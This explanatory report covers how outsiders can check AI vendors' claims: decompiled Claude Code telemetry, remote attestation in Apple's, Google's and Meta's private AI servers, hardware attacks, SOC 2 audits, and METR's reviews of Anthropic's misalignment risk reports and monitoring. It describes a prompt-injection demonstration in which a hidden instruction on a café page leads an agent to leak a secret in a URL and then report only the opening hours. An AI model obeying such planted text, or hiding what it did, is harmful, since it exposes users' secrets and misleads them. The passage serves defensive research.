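Even without official source code, an outsider can inspect the binary. The command `strings` lists readable text in a file, which often includes web addresses and the names of settings. A decompiler turns the program back into something like source code, usually without the original function and variable names.

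In *How Claude Code tracks your coding sessions*, Rakutko decompiled Claude Code and compared the result with source code that Anthropic had accidentally released. He found 838 types of telemetry event. One records whether the user's prompt contains a swear word or a phrase such as "this sucks", but doesn't include the prompt itself. He also found 40 types of background request to a model, for jobs such as naming a session or summarizing a long conversation. A network recording would show these requests, but not why the program makes them.

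Several of his findings differ from Anthropic's documentation:

| Subject | Rakutko's reading of the program | Anthropic's documentation |
|---|---|---|
| File paths | Telemetry contains hashes of paths, but also the first word of each terminal command as written | Usage metrics include no code or file paths |
| Outside companies | Datadog, off unless Anthropic enables it | Sentry, for error reports; no mention of Datadog |
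| `DO_NOT_TRACK` | The program ignores it | It turns off the session surveys |
| Detailed tracing | A remote setting decides if the user hasn't | Off unless the user sets two variables |

The first three entries on Anthropic's side come from its data usage page as of May 2026, and the last comes from its *Monitoring usage*. Differences between versions could explain the discrepancies over Sentry and `DO_NOT_TRACK`.

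The discrepancy over file paths is the most important. If Claude runs a script with the command `./deploy-prod.sh`, the first word of the command is a file path, so Anthropic's statement is false if the program still sends that word. Rakutko also found that fragments of paths and commands can get into error messages.

A network recording could settle this. The tester creates a harmless script called `canary-7k2qx9.sh`, asks Claude Code to run it as `./canary-7k2qx9.sh`, and searches for that name in the requests to `/api/event_logging/batch`, the address Rakutko gives for telemetry. The name will also appear in requests to the model, where it is expected. Because every event name starts with `tengu_`, searching for that prefix shows whether the telemetry is readable.

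The control run needs telemetry turned off. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, setting `DISABLE_TELEMETRY` to any non-empty value does this, even `0`. A tester who switches between `1` and `0` will therefore record two runs without telemetry and may wrongly conclude that the program never sends any. To turn telemetry back on, the tester has to remove the variable or leave it empty.

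### Listing what remote settings can do

A vendor can change a program's behavior through a remote setting even when the program exactly matches its published source code, as happened when Grok Build's uploads stopped. Reviewers can list these settings from the source code and explain what each one does, but they can't see how the vendor has currently set them.

To make the list, a reviewer finds the function that reads settings from the server and every place in the code that uses it. For each setting, the reviewer records the built-in default, what changes when the vendor turns it on, and whether a local setting takes priority. This works best for on/off settings. If the server can also send a web address or a command, the reviewer can't determine every possible result from the source.

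Rakutko's analysis includes such a list for Claude Code's telemetry. Anthropic can remotely enable reports to Datadog and increase the share of events recorded. It can't remotely add the text of prompts to telemetry, because only a variable on the user's machine controls that. zhanghandong, who also read the code, describes a setting that can only turn telemetry off. It lets Anthropic shut down either its own telemetry channel or Datadog's without releasing an update.

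In the code Rakutko examined, the remote setting for detailed tracing applies only if the user hasn't explicitly turned tracing on or off. Users who don't want tracing are therefore safer setting `CLAUDE_CODE_ENHANCED_TELEMETRY_BETA` to `0` than relying on Anthropic's statement that it is off by default.

The list needs updating with each release. Outsiders can track at least some of the additions. For example, Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.201* (2026) identifies a new remote setting for session authentication.

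In Grok Build's published code, the session upload function Willison found always returns an error, so no remote setting can make that function upload anything in a copy compiled from that source. The code for sending files to Google's storage is still there, however, and a reviewer would have to check whether anything else uses it.

A vendor can make such reviews more useful by letting users turn remote settings off. On November 6, 2026, Anthropic added the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_DISABLE_FEATURE_FLAGS`, which stops Claude Code from fetching these settings and leaves each one at its built-in default. Turning off telemetry already stopped the fetching, but with the new variable a tester can leave telemetry on and see what the program sends without instructions from the server. The results may not apply to the product most people use, because some features stop working. In auto mode, for example,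 Claude Code by default asks about or refuses actions that Anthropic's server can't check.

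## Checking what software runs on the vendor's servers

Rebuilding Confer's server image doesn't show whether Confer's servers are running it, and a dishonest vendor could program a server to report a false version number. Remote attestation avoids this problem because the processor, rather than the vendor's software, signs a statement of what the machine loaded.

The processor can do this if it has a trusted execution environment. The hardware encrypts the memory of software running in that environment, so the machine's operating system and administrator can't read users' requests while the server processes them. Some GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models, now have a similar mode.

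### The steps of an attestation

Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, describes three checks: the signature, the software's hash and the freshness of the reply. With the steps around them, the process goes like this:

1. As the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software and configuration it loads. This hash is called a measurement.
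2. The user's device sends the server a new random number.
3. The processor signs the measurement, the random number and the server's public encryption key. The processor's manufacturer has issued a certificate for the signing key.
4. The device checks the signature against that certificate and looks for its random number in the reply.
5. The device compares the measurement with a public list of approved software.
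6. If everything matches, the device encrypts the request so that only the software it has just checked can decrypt it.

Each step prevents a different kind of cheating:

| Omission | What could happen |
|---|---|
| The device doesn't check the signature | Any computer could send the measurement of approved software without running it |
| The device doesn't compare the measurement | Genuine hardware running a program that copies every prompt would pass |
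| There is no fresh random number | The server could resend an old attestation from before someone changed its software |
| The attestation doesn't cover the encryption key | A machine in the middle could pass on a genuine attestation, substitute its own key and read the request |
| The list isn't public | The vendor could approve a special version for one user without anyone noticing |
| The device sends the request before checking | A failed check would come too late |

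A programming mistake can also cause software to skip a check. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) reports that the security company NCC Group found a fragile check in an open-source library that Google uses for these connections. One function confirms that the encrypted connection belongs to the attested machine, but it reported success even when it had received no successful attestation. The function should always receive one in normal use, but the reviewers recommended that it report a failure if it doesn't.

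Anyone who can edit the program that connects to an attested service can test whether it rejects servers whose measurement doesn't match the approved one. The tester changes one character of the approved measurement and tries to connect. If the program still sends a request, it isn't enforcing the match. This test doesn't work on an iPhone, where the checks are part of system software that users can't edit.

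### Why the list needs a transparency log

A public web page of approved measurements isn't enough, because the vendor could add a harmful version for an hour and then delete the entry. A transparency log makes such deletions detectable.

The log's operator could still show users' devices one history and researchers another. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a split view. It is hard to detect from a single device because each history looks complete. The log's readers can detect it by comparing the histories they received, or independent witnesses can keep copies.

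A log doesn't stop a vendor from approving harmful software, but it leaves evidence that the vendor can't quietly remove. If someone also saves the servers' attestations, an auditor can later check what ran on a given day, as Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple promises that Private Cloud Compute (PCC), its servers for AI, uses the data in a request only to answer that request, keeps none of the data afterwards and never makes it available to Apple's staff. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the system is meant to enforce these limits.

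The device checks the certificates and measurements of particular servers, which Apple calls nodes, and then encrypts the request for them. Other equipment in the data center passes the request along but can't decrypt it. After a node answers, its software deletes the data. The node also generates a new random key for its storage at every restart and doesn't save the old one, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

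Erasure at restart is the stronger protection because the hardware enforces it, while deletion after each request depends on the software working correctly. Apple limits the damage from a bug by periodically clearing the memory areas that handle user data. It also left out remote login and general-purpose logging. Only predefined logs and metrics can leave a node.

### Requests that Apple can't steer

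An attacker who secretly controlled one node would want to send a particular person's requests to it. Apple tries to prevent this by hiding who sent each request. A relay run by another company removes the device's internet address, and a single-use credential proves that the request is authorized without identifying the user. The load balancer therefore suggests nodes for each request without information about who sent it.

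The device then encrypts the request for only a few nodes. If there were 1,000 nodes and each request went to an arbitrary set of 10, an attacker who controlled one node could decrypt at most about 1% of requests and couldn't choose whose.

The protection is weaker against someone who also controls the load balancer. Apple says outsiders can use statistics to detect bias in how the load balancer chooses servers, but *PCC*, a June 2024 review by the security company Trail of Bits, argues that such an attacker could fake the statistics unless the audit takes place at the network level. The prompt may also contain a name or address that identifies the user, even after their identity is removed from the routing information.

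### What researchers can inspect

Apple promised to publish the software image of every production version of PCC, including the operating system and applications, and to record the measurements in a transparency log. Users' devices send data only to nodes whose measurements are in the log.

However, Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software after a version enters the log, or less if relevant software updates come out sooner. A harmful version could therefore handle requests for weeks before outsiders could examine it. The log would ensure that they could discover the problem later, but it wouldn't protect people who had already used that version.

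Most of what Apple publishes is compiled software. In October 2024, Apple released a security guide and the source code for some key components, including the code that creates and checks attestations, the program that filters logs before they leave a node, and the research tools. The source for the whole system isn't public.

Apple also released a Virtual Research Environment, which runs a slightly modified copy of the PCC software on a Mac with an Apple chip. This makes it possible to look for leftover data:

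1. Choose a version from the transparency log, download its image and check that the measurements match.
2. Start the image in the research environment and send it a prompt containing a canary.
3. After the reply, search the logs and any storage the tools can reach for the canary.
4. Repeat with requests that fail or stop halfway, since error handling is a common source of accidental logging.

Finding a canary in a log that could leave the node would be strong evidence against Apple's promise. Not finding one is weaker evidence that Apple keeps it, partly because the simulation can't reveal faults in the physical servers.

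### Who controls Apple's keys

Trail of Bits called the design excellent from a conventional security standpoint, but warned that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because "Apple effectively owns the attestation keys". Apple makes the chips, certifies their keys, approves the software and writes the code on the user's device that checks the attestations. If Apple certified the key of a machine built to misreport its software, an iPhone could not independently detect this.

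Apple's design makes such cheating harder to hide. Before sealing a server, Apple takes high-resolution images of its components and activates a switch that detects tampering. When the server reaches the data center, several teams check it again using independent records, and an observer from outside Apple monitors the process. The server gets the certificate that users' devices require only after these checks.

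These measures protect users well against a thief, a dishonest supplier or a small group of employees, but not against a decision by Apple as a whole. Outsiders can't repeat the inspections, so customers depend on the observer and on accountants. For example, in Apple's *SOC 3* (2025), Ernst & Young examines Apple's statement about its controls over the system that prepares PCC servers, for the year to July 31, 2025.

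Trail of Bits based its review on Apple's announcement, before Apple had released any code. It noted that Apple's promise to leave no trace makes sense only if Apple uses Private Cloud Compute to answer requests and not to train models, since a trained model retains information from its training data.

### The move to Google Cloud

In June 2026, Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centers, where it runs on other companies' chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers use Intel processors with TDX, Intel's version of a trusted execution environment, along with NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. NVIDIA says the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation.

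This changes whom users have to trust:

| Role | Apple's data centers | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the building | Apple | Google |
| Makes the main hardware | Apple | Intel, NVIDIA and Google |
| Vouches for the hardware's identity | Apple | At least two independent vendors, for components that could leak user data if compromised |
| Approves the software | Apple | Apple |

More companies are now involved, so flaws could occur in more places. But where Apple requires two independent vendors, a false statement from one shouldn't be enough to pass the checks on a user's device. This partly addresses Trail of Bits' criticism, although Apple still decides which software its devices accept.

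Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in PCC. It treats everything from the firmware to the applications as software that outsiders must be able to inspect, rather than relying on the chips' isolation alone. Some of the protections weren't finished at the June launch. Apple wrote that it would phase in the complete set during the summer preview, so early requests may not have had all of them.

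Apple promised researchers access to live PCC nodes in a special research mode, through its program that pays for reports of security flaws. That would let them test the actual hardware, which they can't do with the simulation on a Mac.

### Google's and Meta's versions

Google's Private AI Compute does a similar job for Android phones. Google paid NCC Group to review it between April and September 2025, and ten consultants spent 100 working days on the project.

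| | Apple's PCC | Google's Private AI Compute, as of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company publishes | Software images, measurements and some source code | Hashes of the server programs, plus the source of the connection library |
| Who can check it | Any researcher can examine the images; users' devices check the measurements | Anyone can read the list of hashes; Google planned to let experts inspect the attestations later |
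| What outside reviewers found | Trail of Bits praised the design but criticized Apple's control of the keys | NCC Group found several flaws, including a timing weakness that might identify users, and rated it hard to exploit |
| What users can see | A report of requests they can export | Requests in the phone's network logs, on Pixel devices |

An outsider who has only the hashes, not the programs, can see that Google replaced a server program but can't find out what either version does.

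The two systems also differ in who checks the attestation. An Apple device does this itself by comparing a node's measurement with the public log. In the Android system that Anderson and colleagues reviewed, users rely on Google to do the check. The phone trusts a long-lived key built into its software. Google stores the matching secret key in an internal service, which decrypts data only for a server with a valid token. Another internal Google system, Borg Prime, issues the token after checking the server's attestation.

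NCC Group concluded that Google had strongly limited the risk from rogue employees, but that the company "as a whole organization" could still expose user data. For example, Borg Prime could issue a token to a modified server that copied requests. The reviewers considered this unavoidable because Google also designs the chips that process the data. Users must therefore trust Google with the hardware, but that is no reason Google couldn't publish more of the software.

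The review excluded the phone apps and the AMD processor platform that provides the isolation. The reviewers also had to accept Google's explanations on some points. To check that a crash didn't save a copy of the server's memory, they watched over a shared screen while Google crashed three programs. They saw no memory copy, but noticed that developers could read the programs' error messages, where user data might appear. Google replied that it automatically removes such data, but acknowledged that the removal could have bugs.

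Meta announced Private Processing in April 2025 for WhatsApp features such as summaries of unread messages. It combines isolated servers with a relay run by another company. Meta said it would record hashes of the server software in an outside log, give researchers the software images and let users see a log of requests in the app. As described, this plan is closer to Apple's approach than to Google's.

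### Attested software can still leak

Attestation doesn't remove the need to read the code. Shiina and colleagues point out that a trusted execution environment doesn't restrict what software sends over the network or writes to disk, so an approved program that sent every prompt to the vendor would still pass every check.

Even well-designed software often has to let some data out. An agent can't search the web without sending a query, and the query may reveal what the user is working on. Vendors may also want to know about misuse. In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which uses automated systems to look for dangerous patterns across a customer's related requests. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert, and the customer gets the details.

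A short alert reveals little, but many alerts together can reveal more. If each alert had 16 possible values, it could carry 4 bits of information, and a thousand alerts could carry up to 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. That is enough for several passwords if someone had designed the system to leak them. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done this, but Shiina and colleagues describe the total amount of information that alerts can carry as an open problem.

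A prototype called CORDE keeps user data inside the protected server unless the server first records what it is about to send, to whom and why. The software sends the data only after it receives confirmation that the record is in a protected log. The user can read these records later.

Researchers at the company Acompany demonstrated this with an invented secret. A user gave an agent the secret and told it not to send it to outside services, then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's page contained a hidden instruction to put the secret in a web address and open that address. The agent did so, then told the user only the opening hours. The leak was visible in the log, which contained the full address.

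The vendor runs the log, so users need a way to notice missing records. The log software numbers each user's records consecutively. When a user requests their records, they send a new random number and receive a signed reply containing that number and the number of their latest record, *n*. If every record from 1 to *n* is present with a valid signature, none is missing. To prevent a split view, users also check beforehand that the AI server writes to the same log they will read.

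Recording every request increased the average time from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%, on 723 test tasks in which an agent often used outside services. Recording therefore adds little delay, at least when running the model takes most of the time. All 13,402 requests that reached those services matched a record.

CORDE has some important limits:

- It records leaks but doesn't prevent them. In the café example, the secret was gone before the user could read the log.
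- The vendor could hide information in a harmless-looking message. The researchers assume that vendors won't, because the record would remain as evidence.
- Users have to trust the software that runs the model, which the automatic code checks don't cover.
- It doesn't cover indirect leaks through timing, or what recipients do with the data.

Encryption also leaves the size of messages visible. NCC Group noted that Google's system doesn't add padding, so someone watching the network can estimate the length of a request and its answer from the number of bytes sent.

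### Physical attacks on the hardware

Attestation can be trusted only if the signing key in the processor stays secret. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that can extract such keys from up-to-date Intel and AMD servers. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign false attestations for a machine that has no protection. The researchers showed that this also undermines NVIDIA's GPU protection, which relies on the processor beside the GPU.

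The equipment for TEE.fail cost under $1,000, but an attacker also needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Battering RAM, which another group published shortly before, used a device costing about $50 to attack servers with an older type of memory. Intel and AMD replied that these protections aren't designed to stop such physical attacks.

An ordinary hacker on the internet can't meet the first condition, but a cloud company or a vendor with its own servers can. The attacks therefore matter most when a vendor claims that even it can't read its customers' data. CORDE wouldn't help, because its design assumes the hardware is secure.

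Apple's approach is stronger here because it assumes that an attacker may have physical access. A key stolen from a server bought on the open market shouldn't work, since that server isn't in Apple's hardware ledger. A forged Intel attestation also shouldn't be enough where Apple requires a second vendor's confirmation. Customers of other services should ask whether the attestation identifies a particular machine in a guarded building, or only shows that some genuine Intel or AMD processor signed it.

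### Which services offer attested processing

As of early December 2026, most people who use attested AI processing probably do so through features built into their phones. The main chatbot companies are further behind:

| Service | Status |
|---|---|
| Apple's PCC | In use in Apple's data centers and, since June 2026, on Google Cloud |
| Google's Private AI Compute | In use for features on Pixel phones |
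| Microsoft's Azure AI Confidential Inferencing | Announced for business customers in 2024 |
| OpenAI's Private Inference | In testing with a small group of business customers |
| Anthropic | Published a design for confidential inference in June 2025 |
| Phala, NEAR AI and Venice | Smaller providers that advertise attested processing |

OpenAI introduced Private Inference at its developer conference on September 29 and announced the customer test on November 25 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). OpenAI describes the servers as "attested confidential environments". 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that the product is still in early (alpha) testing and has no published price. Private Inference doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

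凤凰网 describes this as part of a shift from promising not to look at customers' data to building systems in which the vendor can't see it. That description is too strong for one of its examples, Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, because keeping stored conversations under the customer's control doesn't by itself prove what software handles them while the model is running.

An "attested" label also doesn't guarantee that nothing will leak. In a recent test, the security researcher HD Moore put fake secrets in prompts to many AI providers and watched for anyone trying to use them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to other companies' models, then disconnected three providers. According to Miller, one of them was apparently Phala, which offers processing only in trusted execution environments.

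Miller doesn't establish how Phala's canary leaked, so the case doesn't show that the hardware failed. A prompt can leak before it reaches the protected server, for example at a reseller that decrypts it, or afterwards if the approved software sends it elsewhere. One provider out of three is also too few to show that attested services are worse than others. But Moore's method works without the vendor's help, and it can expose leaks that go undetected even when the attestation is valid.

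Even a well-run service may not withstand every opponent. Ansari found that none of the twenty mechanisms in the September survey was adequate against an AI system's operator if that operator had the resources of a state.

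## Relying on an outside auditor

Vendors sometimes let outside auditors check things that hardware attestation can't show, such as whether employees follow the vendor's procedures or whether its safety tests support its conclusions. Customers then see only the auditor's report, and to use it well they have to work out what the auditor examined.

### Reading a SOC 2 report

Business customers often ask AI vendors for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's controls, which are the rules and procedures it uses to manage risks. One control might require a manager to approve each engineer's access to customer data. The accountant judges the controls against criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

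Auditors' reports come in two types. Suppose a vendor has a nightly job that deletes chats older than 30 days. For a Type I report, the auditor checks whether this control was in place and suitably designed on one particular date. If the job broke the next day, the report would still be accurate. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the control worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Neither type covers anything after the date or period it examines. Vendors often cover the time since then with a letter stating that nothing important has changed, but the auditor doesn't check that letter.

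| Question | Where to look | Reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed the report, and who paid? | The auditor's opinion, at the front | The state licensing board has no record of the accounting firm |
| Which product and dates does it cover? | The opinion and the system description | The AI product isn't in the description, or the period ended long ago |
| Which claim did the auditor test? | The list of controls | No control matches the promise the reader cares about |
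| How did the auditor test it? | The description of each test | The auditor only asked employees whether they followed the procedure |
| What went wrong? | The results of each test | The same control failed last year |
| What did the auditor leave out? | The sections on suppliers and customers' duties | The auditor excluded the company that hosts the model |

The vendor normally chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial audits, so payment alone is no reason to reject a report. The vendor also writes the controls that the auditor checks, which is a bigger limitation because a vendor can pass by promising little.

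Auditors usually test a sample. Suppose a vendor received 400 deletion requests and missed the deadline on 20 of them. If the auditor picks 25 requests at random, there is about a 27% chance that the sample includes none of the 20. A sample drawn from the vendor's system also can't include requests that the system lost before recording them. Auditors often omit the sample size when they find no problems, so a customer may have to ask for it.

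When a test fails, the auditor lists an exception. For example, the auditor might find that 2 of 25 former employees kept their accounts for a month after leaving. The auditor can still give a clean opinion if other controls limit the damage, so customers should read the test results as well as the opinion.

### Telemetry and approvals in a SOC 2 audit

A clean SOC 2 report can be accurate even if the vendor's product constantly sends telemetry. In the privacy category, the auditor considers whether the company handles personal information as it told users it would, so sending telemetry is consistent with the privacy notice if the notice discloses it. A vendor could also upload whole repositories, as xAI did, and still pass the security tests because it protected the uploaded files well.

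These audits are even less likely to cover a promise that an agent asks before acting. An auditor might confirm that a second engineer reviewed each change to the agent's permission gate. That is useful evidence of how the vendor manages its code, but it doesn't show that the gate stops every deletion or that the model asks when there is no gate.

A vendor could bring these promises into the audit by writing controls for them. A control for telemetry might be, "Before each release, we record the program's traffic with telemetry off, and we don't release it if any report appears." A Type II auditor could then choose several releases and check the recordings. Customers who care about a particular promise should ask the vendor which control covers it.

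### The allegations against Delve

A SOC 2 report is only as reliable as the work behind it, and in March 2026 an anonymous group accused the startup Delve of supplying reports without that work. Delve's software uses AI agents to gather evidence and prepare companies for audits. The company promised to cut this process from months to days. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023, and Kocalar told Inc. in January 2026 that it had over 1,000 customers.

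In *Delve* (2026), published on Substack, a group calling itself DeepDelver alleges that the company Delve produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved the reports without proper checks. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group consists of former customers who worked from a leaked spreadsheet. They allege that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors, and that draft reports already contained conclusions and test procedures.

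Delve denied fabricating audit reports, and Kaushik called the allegations misleading, according to DevelopmentCorporate's *The Delve Whistleblower Files*. The same article reports that a Delve employee gave DeepDelver internal screenshots and videos on March 28. Its conclusion that Delve's defense had collapsed goes too far, because the new material also reached the public through the accusers. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that Kaushik called the source a hacker, that the startup investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve, and that a class action followed. The investor's decision and the lawsuit show that people took the accusations seriously, but neither is a finding that they are true.

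No court, regulator or auditors' body appears to have published a finding on whether the reports were fake, but some coverage, including WeMoral's, presents the fraud as fact. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver says he has not verified the allegations but considers them specific enough to take seriously.

The similar wording is weaker evidence than it first appears, because auditors use templates and small companies that rent the same cloud services often have much the same controls. Repeated nonsense would suggest that nobody read the reports closely, but it wouldn't show that nobody did the tests. Conclusions written before the tests would be much more serious. To settle the matter, an investigator would need the auditors' working papers, which should show who examined which evidence and when.

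A low price can also be a warning sign. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* reports that customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included a Type II report and other certifications. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, $6,000 would pay for 30 hours of work, even if none of the money went to Delve's software.

A customer who receives a suspiciously generic report can ask the accounting firm directly which systems it examined, how many items it tested and who supplied the evidence. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on certifications may be liable if those certifications turn out to be flawed.

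### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Claims about the safety of AI models are harder to audit than SOC 2 controls because there are no agreed criteria. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI. Companies don't make standardized claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

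METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports assessing the risk of catastrophe from its models. These reviews show why readers should separate an auditor's view of a conclusion from its view of the evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

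The next report, published in August, covered February to July 2026. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with claims about what the models can do covertly, how likely they are to be misaligned and how well safeguards would limit the harm.

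METR's review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on October 20. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their agreement is therefore a poor guide to the risk from later, more capable models.

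For this review, METR read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who read only the public report would probably have had too much confidence in one of the safeguards.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal report, so they assessed Anthropic's account of its evidence. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback.

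### More access and more redactions

On November 5, METR published two documents based on much deeper access. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

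Readers can check less of the reasoning this time. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

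Such a list lets readers tell which conclusions are based on hidden data and have to be taken on trust. It doesn't replace the evidence, though. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion from it.

For an earlier review, METR received answers to more than two dozen questions it had asked, along with a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public report, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Asking questions lets an evaluator follow up on what a company left out of its report.

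### The terms for outside evaluators

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish all the relevant information because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to examine that information and publish reasoned conclusions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four groups, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

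| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six people from METR; SecureBio and Accenture have separate arrangements | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access and scope | METR gets employee-like access for risk assessments; the others get less | Each group works inside the company within an agreed scope |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
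| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports; the others have more limited rights | The groups publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team also has company equipment and workspace. An evaluator who works inside the company and can search its systems depends less on the company to choose the relevant documents. An agreed scope can limit this advantage. If an OpenAI assessor's scope covered only pre-release testing, a clean result would not be evidence about what happened to the model after release.

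The right to publish is valuable too, and Boero (2026) emphasizes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't block METR's conclusions. But redactions can remove most of what a reader would need to check those conclusions, as they did in the November 5 assessment. Delays matter most when a finding concerns a model already in use, because people may rely on the model for weeks before they learn of the problem. Readers of any such report should look for the date the evaluator finished the work as well as the publication date.

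*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence and staff for the job, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties this close would probably have to step aside.

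METR has repeatedly criticized Anthropic's evidence, which suggests that these ties don't prevent METR from publishing unwelcome findings. The ties could still affect which questions METR asks, which is harder for outsiders to observe. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger, because METR can publish a warning but can't order Anthropic to stop using a model.

### Confirming that a test ran on a particular model

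Even an independent evaluator can't always prove which model it tested. A vendor might supply one version for the evaluation and another to the public. The evaluator also has to protect its test questions, because a model trained on them could score well without being safer. If the evaluator sends the questions through the vendor's ordinary service, the vendor can read them. The evaluator could run the test on its own machines instead, but the vendor would have to hand over the model's weights. These are the numbers that make up the trained model, and they are among the vendor's most valuable secrets.

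Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running the test inside a trusted execution environment with remote attestation:

1. The evaluator uploads its encrypted test code and questions, and the vendor uploads its encrypted model. Each first checks that the machine is running the agreed software.
2. The protected software decrypts both, computes their hashes, runs the test and releases only an overall score.
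3. The hardware signs a statement that connects the score to the two hashes, and the statement goes into a public transparency log.
4. When a user later sends a prompt, another protected machine checks that the model it has loaded matches the hash in the log. The user receives the answer with a signed statement that it came from the tested model.

The last step connects the audit to the product. Without it, the log would prove that some model passed, but users couldn't tell whether they were using that model.

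Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's servers with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran 500 prompts from each of three tests. The protected environment couldn't use a GPU and had little memory, so they compressed the model:

| | Compressed model, protected | Compressed model, unprotected | Full-precision model on a GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on a knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
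| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens (pieces of text) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

Protection itself barely changed the scores. Accuracy fell mainly because the model was compressed and had less room for text. An auditor therefore can't assume that the compressed model's score holds for the full one. The system can prove that one is a compressed copy of the other, but not that they behave the same way.

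The prototype was also too slow for ordinary use. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes almost three minutes. According to the prices in the paper's table, the protected version cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The figure of 21.7 times in the paper's summary is for the unprotected version. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times.

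Google and its partners have since used such a GPU to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with secret questions on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026, *Double Blind Evals*). The questions came from a reserve that no model had processed. The nonprofit AVERI encrypted them, decrypted the answers and judged the results, while Google kept control of the model's weights. The team also ran a separate set of secret questions from Singapore's AI safety institute.

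Each side has to approve the other's code before it runs, since a malicious program could copy the secrets out of the protected machine. This is a problem when the code itself is secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Gemini depended on some of Google's private code, and rewriting that code would have taken too much work, so AVERI accepted a setup it could not fully inspect. Outsiders also can't reproduce the individual builds of the operating system, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

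This last weakness matters because Google owned the model and also ran the cloud. A protected machine keeps data hidden from the cloud company, provided that company doesn't collude with the chip's maker. Here, Google was the party that was not supposed to see the questions, and it had physical access to the servers, which attacks such as TEE.fail require. Nothing suggests that Google looked, but AVERI would have been better protected if a third company had run the machine.

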